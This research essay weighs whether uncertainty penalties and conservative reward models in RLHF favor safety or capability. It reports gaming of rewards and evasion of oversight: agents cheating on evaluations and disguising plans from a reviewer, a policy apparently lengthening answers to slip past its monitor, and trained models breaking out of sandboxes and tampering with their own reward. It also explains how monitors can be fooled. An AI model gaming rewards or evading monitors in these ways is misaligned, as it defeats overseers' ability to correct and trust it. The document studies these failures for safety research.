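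The agents may have learned in training to focus this much on a scorer, but the investigation covered only the days around the attack and excluded earlier training incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehavior. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

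To test this link, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations that drew on the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its own incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause.

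In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model, changed the environments and resumed training.

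The honesty reward most closely resembles the failures that conservative rewards address. Anthropic doesn't say how it computed that reward, but honesty is hard to check without a learned judge. An uncertainty penalty might have saved those three days, but only if the judges in an ensemble had disagreed about answers full of disclaimers.

In April, after creating environments faster than it could check them, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. A frontier company was therefore limited by how quickly it could find and fix errors in its rewards, but most of the fixes it describes are to the environments and the process for reviewing them.

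OpenAI's account also suggests that better grading matters. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, while the newer Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several lines of work, including "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". OpenAI doesn't say how much the grading contributed or whether it used uncertainty estimates.

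### How the answer depends on the task

Errors in learned rewards don't limit training runs on mathematics and contest programming, because developers can avoid using learned rewards for them. A better training recipe, a larger model or more hard problems will improve these runs more than an uncertainty penalty.

The scaling view is most convincing for writing, advice and other open-ended work, where developers stop early because they distrust the reward, even though longer training would still be fairly cheap. But the evidence comes from one company's choices in 2025 and a study of rubrics in two fields. It also doesn't show how much of the problem a conservative reward would solve. A penalty on disagreement could make a policy less likely to exploit a lenient verifier, but it couldn't add a criterion that everyone had left out.

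Long agent tasks are harder to classify because their rewards can combine tests, rubrics and learned judges. Flawed rewards have interrupted this kind of training at Anthropic, so reward errors, broadly defined, do limit it. But a conservative reward model can correct only the part of the reward that comes from a model. It can't fix an impossible task or a test that accepts a fake solution. Slow evaluation can also limit agent training, and it is why DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering by the time of R1.

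How much this matters for the largest runs overall depends on how they divide their compute among these tasks, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses in its account of the pauses. The share that depends on learned judges could well grow. Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to master any task that a verifier can check effectively. As developers finish those tasks, more of the remaining work will be the kind for which DeepSeek limited its use of a reward model to 400 steps.

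## Whether developers would do this work anyway

DeepSeek cut its preference training short because it distrusted the reward, so it already has a reason to improve that reward. If most developers are in the same position and would build better ensembles and uncertainty penalties without help from safety researchers, then safety researchers who work on these methods make little difference to safety or capabilities.

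In a 2023 forum debate, one commenter applied this reasoning to RLHF. The commenter argued that the safety researchers who worked on it made no difference if developers would have adopted it anyway, and made things worse by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Paul Christiano, whom the Dwarkesh Podcast credits with inventing RLHF, replied that doing something sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

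If a safety researcher publishes an uncertainty penalty today that a company would have developed in two years, the world gets two extra years of reduced reward hacking and of whatever capability the penalty adds. If the company would have needed only six months, both effects shrink to a quarter and the ratio between them stays the same. So research matters less if a company would have done it anyway, but whether it is useful or harmful overall doesn't change unless the company would have done it differently.

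### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in 2023, soon after the success of ChatGPT. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rate highly. More ambitious proposals, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same two steps. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would follow. He wanted to get the basic version working so that research could move on to those problems.

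He didn't think this had sped up AI much. RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He also thought that as RLHF became more valuable, other people would be more certain to develop it. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

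Christiano also thought that avoiding useful research was a bad way to slow AI down. He compared it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them. He thought people would underestimate what models could do for longer, then notice all at once and spend faster. He expected most effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so an early delay would help little.

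Oliver Habryka, who had argued for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to selling AI, disagreed in the comments. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he estimated that it had brought on the order of $10 billion of extra investment into capabilities research.

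Christiano first called this figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka disagreed partly about what to count as AI investment. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including what large technology companies spent internally. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept such an increase. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to four weeks. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

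They also disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI had trained two earlier models differently, text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen between them suggested a real but modest difference. He thought the chat format and easy public access mattered more, and that few people had noticed how good language models had become before ChatGPT's release.

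OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point in a January 2023 interview. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, developers had had access to ChatGPT's model for about ten months, and Altman had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. But text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT, so the model developers had for those ten months was probably trained without a reward model. They lacked both OpenAI's chat product and its RLHF model, so we can't tell which absence explains their failure to build a popular chatbot.

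Anthropic is a better comparison. Christiano said it had trained an extremely similar assistant long before ChatGPT and used it for research without attracting much attention. If that is right, RLHF alone didn't attract the investment, and the decision to release a free product mattered a great deal. Christiano concluded that critics should object to companies deliberately creating hype rather than to safety research that makes a product workable.

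For his own comparison, Habryka used Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, he called it economically unviable and took this as evidence that RLHF had mattered a lot. One commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Another pointed out that average scores on ordinary test questions are a poor guide to how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave. Likewise, if the main commercial benefit of conservative rewards is fewer embarrassing failures, measuring average quality will understate a company's reasons for using them.

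### What later developments can settle

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have dropped the work if someone had convinced him that it accelerated AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no connection to Christiano, and he didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

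DeepSeek comes closer to what he asked for, since it trained R1 with learned preference rewards. But it did so after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous. This is good evidence that companies adopt the method once someone has shown its commercial value, but much weaker evidence about how long they would have taken to discover that value themselves.

Later evidence gives less support to the claim that imitation works nearly as well. After DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on examples, the final stage of reinforcement learning raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 25 points. Only some of that gain can have come from preference rewards, because the same stage also trained on problems with checkable answers. However, Christiano was describing the situation in early 2023, and he expected RLHF to become more important.

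Habryka's $10 billion estimate cannot be tested, because nobody can observe a 2023 without ChatGPT. Christiano expected investors to take notice no later than the release of GPT-4, so later growth in spending is consistent with both his account and Habryka's.

Christiano thought that safety-minded researchers had probably accelerated AI more by training large language models than by developing RLHF. Dario Amodei, who started a safety team at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, has confirmed that the team's work included OpenAI's early work on scaling. But this acceleration came from a deliberate attempt to build more capable models, so it is weak evidence about the side effects of making a reward more reliable.

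An uncertainty penalty is a refinement of RLHF and would presumably have a much smaller effect than ChatGPT did. Even if ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, as Habryka estimates, an improvement with a hundredth of that effect would bring AGI forward by roughly half a day to a day. The hundredth is only an illustration, and the effect could be larger if errors in learned rewards are what limits training on open-ended tasks.

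### Whether robustness can avoid helping capability

In the same interview, Altman described capability and alignment as "almost the same thing" and said that progress on each had helped the other. Christiano objected in the comments that making AI more capable doesn't make it safer, because what matters is how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability. But he agreed that much safety research also makes AI more useful, naming robustness and RLHF as examples. He thought that avoiding all such research would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

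Another commenter thought safety researchers could do better than that. Most research on adversarial robustness, which makes models withstand inputs designed to fool them, does not improve general capability. In image recognition, it even lowers accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test. The commenter wanted researchers to measure how much their work improves general capability and keep that effect as small as possible. Weighing the safety benefits against the capability gains case by case would be better in theory, but competition and wishful thinking make people bad at it.

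Christiano answered that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so anything that makes practical systems more robust also makes them more valuable. The other commenter accepted this but didn't count commercial value as general capability. The commenter argued that a safer product may attract investment, but that this has a very small effect compared with working on capabilities directly.

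Christiano preferred to weigh the two effects, roughly as

safety progress − X · acceleration,

where X is how much safety progress one would give up to avoid a unit of acceleration. He gave the example of a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capability, and preferred it to a project that yields one unit of safety and nothing else. Under the formula, he is right if X is below 9. At an X of 20, the first project would do more harm than good. He also estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects entirely, they would speed up AI by less than 1%, while an extra tenth working on capabilities might speed it up by 3%. He offered these as rough figures and complained that people who worry about such side effects rarely produce estimates of their own.

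Work on conservative rewards counts as both safety and capabilities work under the other commenter's distinction. The commenter divided truthfulness into accuracy, a capability, and calibration and honesty, which are safety goals. A reward model that is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong is well calibrated, so improving its uncertainty estimates would count as safety work. But the commenter's list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, and a policy may well get better at both when it trains on a more reliable reward.

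Dan H, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended settling such questions by experiment, because common sense is an unreliable guide to deep learning. If a method mainly improves the property it targets and leaves other abilities unchanged, that is reasonable evidence that it favors safety. To test an uncertainty penalty this way, researchers would have to measure exploitation separately from skills such as mathematics and programming. Most published experiments report only a gold reward, which doesn't separate the two.

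Whether companies solve the problem unaided also depends on which errors they notice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, disputes the common assumption that systems become robust on their own as they grow more capable. Even systems that play games at a superhuman level are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance. A company that mainly tracks average quality could then fix the errors that noticeably lower it and leave the rare ones.

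Reinforcement learning partly corrects this, because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. A rare error becomes common once training reinforces it, which lowers the average too. A company is most likely to neglect errors that raters also miss, since they barely affect any score it collects.

Christiano's list of worthwhile follow-up research fits this division fairly well. He favored work on failures too rare to show up in the training data and on tasks whose results people can't easily judge. He also rejected the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. Another participant in the debates over RLHF suggested that capability researchers probably wouldn't try something like Redwood Research's attempt to make a reward model's error extremely low. But a company would have good reason to tune the weight of an uncertainty penalty until the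 average gold reward peaks.

### What one developer's own research favored

Developers study these methods themselves. Eisenstein and colleagues worked at Google, and another Google team developed the weight-averaged reward model in *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024). The paper identifies two difficulties for reward models: the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, and the human preferences in that data are inconsistent.

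Their method fine-tunes several reward models and averages them, weight by weight, into one network:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_K)/K,

where φ₁ to φ_K are the weights of the K models. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. But slides from Google DeepMind explain that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough for the average to work. The team varies the training settings to make the networks differ.

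If the differences between the reward models are small, the merged model's score is close to the average of their separate scores. Suppose three reward models have accidentally learned weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1 on the length of a response. The merged model has a weight of 0.1, which removes most of the accidental preference. If all three had instead learned a weight of 0.5 from raters who liked long answers, the merged model would keep the full 0.5.

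The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, which is a large advantage when it has to score millions of responses. In a comparison done outside Google, Fu and colleagues found that training with the merged model left the policy better than the starting model, while training on a plain reward made the policy far worse.

Merging reward models lowers costs but has two drawbacks for safety. It leaves no disagreement between models to penalize, and it requires a shared pretrained model, which rules out the ensembles of separately pretrained models that Eisenstein and colleagues found most robust. A company that merged its models to improve quality and save money would get the benefit of averaging but lose the uncertainty estimate. So even if developers improve their reward models unaided, they may not build the version a safety researcher would have chosen.

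A research paper doesn't show how a company trains its products. The safeguards that DeepSeek describes for R1's preference reward don't include an uncertainty penalty, and in its account of Astra, OpenAI doesn't say whether it used one. So outside researchers who hope to steer companies toward sounder fixes often don't know what those companies already do.

### Handing the research to AI

AI systems may soon do much of this work for both safety researchers and capability teams. Research on conservative rewards should be easy to automate, because an AI system can propose a penalty, run an experiment and measure the gold reward without waiting for a person to judge the result.

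Best-of-n experiments are especially convenient because the sampled responses don't depend on the rule for combining the reward models. Once researchers have stored the responses with every model's score and the gold reward, they can test a new penalty by reranking the same responses, which takes almost no computation. Reinforcement learning is slower to automate because each new reward requires another training run.

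*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a recent Anthropic study, tested how well this kind of automation works on alignment problems. AI agents were given ten failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, using small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

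The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 average 0.34 but have a geometric mean of 0.17. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

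The agents improved their scores on all ten failures. In every case, their top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behavior in almost all the simulated conversations the researchers used as a further check.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost about $130 for that time at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

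The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while people submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores for each failure. If all 150 methods were equally good, chance would still put the highest score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

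A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor detected no cheating in the winning methods, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI researcher more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation itself.

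The most relevant finding for conservative rewards is that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce results that generalized. A gold reward is also a single score, produced by one network. An automated researcher that tests hundreds of penalties against it will favor those that score well because of the gold model's mistakes, much as a policy exploits the mistakes of its reward model. Automating this research safely would therefore require several evaluators trained on different data, and preferably some human judgments held back until the end.

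Anthropic has also tried the method on a model close to one of its products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data meant to reduce all ten failures together in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covers only those ten failures, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

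If such agents can also tune reward models, a safety researcher who tunes them by hand will soon make little difference in either direction. Published research may still matter, since the agents borrowed heavily from it. In a single test on sycophancy, they closed 29% of the gap with a review of earlier papers and 21% without one. But a company can't have its agents fix a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first weakness of their approach, and Schoen would have safety staff do something close to building tests for them. For reward models, that means finding the errors that every member of an ensemble shares with the gold model.

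## Whether the uncertainty signal can be used in ways that favor safety

Most work on conservative rewards subtracts the uncertainty from the reward and keeps training, but a developer can also use the uncertainty estimate to stop the run when too many responses look doubtful, discard the doubtful responses, or have a person or a stronger model judge them. A developer can also seek out doubtful responses to label, because those labels teach the reward model the most. These five uses differ in how much they reduce reward hacking and how much further they let training run, so a developer has some choice between the two effects.

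### One indicator for stopping and subtracting

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses one measurement for both purposes. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from those alone. To drop features unrelated to quality, the training loss favors numbers that predict people's choices and penalizes any other information the numbers carry about the response. In principle, a bad feature that predicts those choices, such as length, would remain after compression, but policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

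The researchers then measured how far a policy's responses lie from the starting model's responses in this compressed space. They used the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)),

where s is the list of numbers for one response, m is the average list for the starting model's responses, and C is their covariance matrix. The distance is in standard deviations. Suppose the starting model's responses have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A response half a unit from the average is then unremarkable in the first direction and five standard deviations out in the second.

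If the starting model's responses roughly follow a bell curve, one can calculate how often an ordinary response would lie that far out. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 1% of the time. The indicator of reward hacking is the share of responses beyond this 1% threshold. In runs against an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

The indicator was tested against labels from GPT-4, which marked a response as hacked if it was badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked responses were consistently outliers, but only in InfoRM's compressed space. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, outliers did not reliably match hacks, so a developer who wants to use this indicator has to train this kind of reward model. The labels also covered only faults that most readers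 would notice, not false claims in ordinary-looking answers.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy against an ordinary reward model and used the indicator to decide when to stop training early. The resulting policy was much better than one trained to the end and also beat one trained with a KL penalty.

A developer can stop optimizing before the gold reward peaks, although this can't raise the peak. In the earlier best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, where the gold reward is 1.0 after the downward bend has reduced it by 1.0. At a divergence of 1, the gold reward is 0.75 and the bend has reduced it by only 0.25. Under this formula, stopping at half the peak's distance d always keeps three quarters of the best gain, with a quarter of the reduction from the bend. A capability team has little reason to give up the last quarter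 of the gain, but someone worried about exploits that barely affect the gold reward might be willing to.

The same distance can also serve as a penalty on the reward while training continues. GPT-4 compared a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and this penalty to one trained with InfoRM alone. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the penalized policy in 28.2% of cases and the other in 24.2%. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone had left some hacking, it preferred the penalized policy by 39.2% to 16.3%. The penalty helped more where there was hacking left to remove, which suggests that it works by preventing hacking. On the helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty also beat one trained on an ensemble with a variance penalty, by 50.3% to 15.9%.

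The researchers derive their penalty as the worst case over plausible reward functions, much as AdvPO does. But their proof treats choosing one reward function for all responses as equivalent to choosing a new one for each response, so the penalty can be stricter than the objective they derive it from.

Using the distance as a penalty also makes it a less reliable warning sign. The indicator stayed low in the penalized runs, but the penalty had trained those policies to keep it low. In the early-stopping run, the reward did not depend on the distance, so a rise in the indicator was independent evidence that something had gone wrong.

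*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward and continues training. Its reward model learns a distribution of rewards from human comparisons, and the penalty applies where that distribution is too uncertain. In the paper's sample answers, a policy trained on ordinary rewards dwells excessively on safety, while the penalized policy answers helpfully. GPT-4 counted the same needless caution as hacking in the InfoRM experiments.

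### Penalizing doubtful responses or discarding them

Under GRPO, discarding a response can have quite a different effect from penalizing it. In the earlier example of three honest responses and one exploit, a large enough penalty moves the policy away from the exploit. If the developer discards the exploit instead, the remaining three rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

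Researchers compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 992 programming problems and left a loophole that let the model define its own version of the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the model this would work. Before training, it exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it cheated on 79% of test problems.

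The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected exploits. In some runs, they penalized a flagged answer by as much reward as a correct solution earned. In others, they discarded flagged answers from the update. With a perfect monitor, penalizing reduced cheating to about zero and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained either way also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Discarding worked slightly less well because some answers solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. These answers stayed in the update, so overwriting became more common.

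Perfect monitors rarely exist outside such experiments, so the researchers also tested less accurate ones. These were the perfect monitor with 10% or 30% of its verdicts flipped, a simple classifier (a probe) trained on the model's internal activations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of the answers. Less accurate monitors left the model worse at programming, because honest answers lost reward or were dropped from training. At equal monitor accuracy, discarding reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalizing did. But cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs with discarding and in only one with a penalty.

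Accuracy alone did not determine whether a run learned to cheat. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet none of the three runs that used it for a penalty learned to cheat. The monitor with random errors was right 90% of the time, but one of the three runs that used it for a penalty learned to cheat.

That failed run shows how large the penalty for a caught exploit has to be. An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting. An exploit earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if it was caught. With 90% caught, exploits earned 0.8 on average, still more than an honest wrong answer. For exploits to earn less, the penalty has to be more than 3 divided by the share of exploits caught, which is about 3.3 for a monitor that catches 90% and 4.3 for one that catches 70%. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest answers flagged by mistake.

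In one run, the model may have learned to evade its monitor, Claude Haiku, which judged long answers less accurately. The model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs. The monitor flagged nearly all of them, and the researchers' rule discarded those answers, so the few exploits the monitor missed made up almost the entire update, and cheating took over. There were too few runs to be sure that the model was evading the monitor, but across the runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish.

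These monitors looked for cheating directly, whereas disagreement within an ensemble would also flag some honest but unusual answers. A larger penalty can make up for exploits that a monitor misses at random, but not for errors that all the reward models share, because disagreement catches none of those.

### Asking a stronger judge

A system can also consult a second model when the reward model's score is uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before giving a verdict and costs far more to run.

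Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward, so it doesn't need the common zero point whose absence causes trouble for ensembles. Its uncertainty is higher for pairs less like the 6,766 in its training data. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, training uses the predicted difference. Otherwise, R1 picks the better response or declares a tie. Each response's advantage is its average lead over the other responses to the same prompt, so results from the reward model and R1 can be used in the same calculation. The method ignores uncertainty that comes from divided human opinion, because a stronger judge can't do much to reduce it.

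The table shows how often the combined system picked the better response on RewardBench, by the number of pairs sent to R1 and the method used to choose them.

| Share of pairs sent to R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending R1 only the most uncertain 42% of pairs captured most of the benefit of sending it every pair, in a little over half the time. R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests that they were harder.

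The effect on trained policies was much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard when it was trained with the fast reward model alone. It won 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when R1 judged about as many pairs chosen at random. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers, so these figures don't show whether the policies exploited the reward less.

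Sending only uncertain pairs to R1 misses the fast reward model's confident mistakes, just as subtracting uncertainty from the reward does. R1 comes from a different company and might well catch those mistakes, but it never receives the pairs. A developer could also send R1 a small random sample, though the table shows that random pairs improve accuracy less per call. These random checks are the only part of such a system that can reveal confident mistakes, so a safety team would have a reason to pay for them even if they barely raise average accuracy.

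Xu and colleagues also suggest having people label the most uncertain cases and adding those labels to the preference data. This could extend training, as new comparisons did in the calculation by Gao and colleagues, whereas a label used only once corrects a single update.

### Seeking out uncertain responses

Labeling the cases where a reward model is least certain is an old idea that didn't work at first. In 2022, Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to label, and this worked no better than choosing at random.

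Two years later, Dwaracherla and colleagues had more success in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws a plausible reward function at random from the uncertainty estimate and picks the response that scores highest under it. It then draws again to pick a second response and requests a preference label for the pair. This often selects responses that might be the best, and rarely selects ones that are uncertain but clearly bad. The method needed far fewer labels than passive sampling to reach high performance. It improved only the reward model, and the language model stayed fixed.

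*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind project with some of the same researchers, trains both together. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. A hundred small heads on the reward model each predicted which response in a pair would win, and the researchers requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. In one example, the prompt is to classify a remark about water in vegetables as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

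With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. Earlier work on active exploration had reported two- to fivefold reductions in labels. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match a billion, but this extrapolates the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times as many labels as they used. Part of the tenfold reduction comes from continually updating the reward model on the policy's latest responses, which helps even when the pairs are chosen at random rather than by uncertainty.

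A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human raters and also scored the final policies, so the results, like those of Coste and colleagues, can't show what happens to errors that raters share.

The comparison separates extension from prevention unusually well. For ordinary training, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best win rate on a test set. The advantage of exploration is therefore a higher peak for the same number of labels, as the scaling view predicts, and not a result of comparing it with a policy that trained too long.

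Earlier versions of this kind of continual training had collapsed. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. If the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of beating another, their signals are normally +0.1 and −0.1. Adding 0.02 would make them +0.12 and −0.08. This change let training run longer without penalizing uncertainty. It may help because making a bad response less likely doesn't determine which text becomes more likely in its place, whereas making a response more likely does.

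This method uses uncertainty only to choose which pair gets labeled. The policy receives no extra reward for uncertain text, unlike in methods that turn the uncertainty penalty into a bonus.

### Two tests of whether a use favors safety

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed judging safety research by whether it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. A method that makes a model both safer and more capable may leave the balance between the two unchanged. They count efficiency and helpfulness as general capabilities, so a tenfold saving in labels would count against exploration by their standard.

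*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) tests safety benchmarks rather than safety methods. Ren and colleagues combined many models' scores on general benchmarks into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then measured how strongly each supposed safety benchmark correlates with this score. If the correlation is high, scores on the safety benchmark will improve as models become more capable, with or without safety research. They found high correlations for many popular safety benchmarks.

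The gold reward and win rates would probably fail this test, because more capable models tend to give better answers. A count of exploits would probably do better, since a more capable model can also find more loopholes. This is a guess, because none of the experiments on the five uses includes such a correlation. If it is right, the programming experiment is the most useful evidence for judging the balance, because the researchers measured cheating and skill separately.

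| Use | Reward hacking | Final quality | Length of training | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract and continue | Less at the old stopping point, perhaps more at the new peak | Higher | Longer | Depends on where training stops |
| Stop the run | No further increase | Avoids a decline but can't exceed the old peak | Shorter | Favors safety, especially before the peak |
| Discard the response | Less if the flags are accurate | Lower if they aren't | About the same | Favors safety somewhat |
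| Ask a judge or a person | Less where the reward model knows it is unsure | Slightly higher | About the same, or longer if the labels improve the reward model | Mixed |
| Seek out uncertain responses | Unmeasured, perhaps less as the reward model improves | Much higher for the same number of labels | Longer | Favors capability |

A developer can also subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward and still stop training at the point where the gold reward peaked without the penalty. This gives the full protection against reward hacking without extending training. But the gold reward would still be rising at that point, so the developer needs to base the decision to stop on something other than measured quality, such as a limit on the number of exploits that reviewers find.

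Researchers can easily bend such verdicts toward their own work, often without noticing, through their choice of baseline. In the programming experiment, the penalty with a perfect monitor looks like a large safety gain when compared with the run that learned to cheat 79% of the time. Compared with the run without a loophole, it brought no safety gain, because neither model cheated. It did bring a small capability gain, because the penalized model solved more problems. Both comparisons are accurate, and which one is relevant depends on whether the developer could have closed the loophole.

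The choice of measure leaves just as much room for doubt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures reward hacking partly with an indicator that its own method lowers. Asghari and colleagues call efficient exploration "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence", but their experiments measure only win rates and labels. They could argue that cheaper labels let people correct a model in more situations, including dangerous ones. Neither test refutes this, because the argument depends on how developers spend the savings.

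Critics can present uncertainty penalties as capability work by comparing policies at their peaks, where extending training counts most, while defenders can compare policies at a fixed distance. Researchers could limit this freedom by choosing the baseline, stopping point and list of exploits before the run, and by having people with no stake in the method count the exploits.
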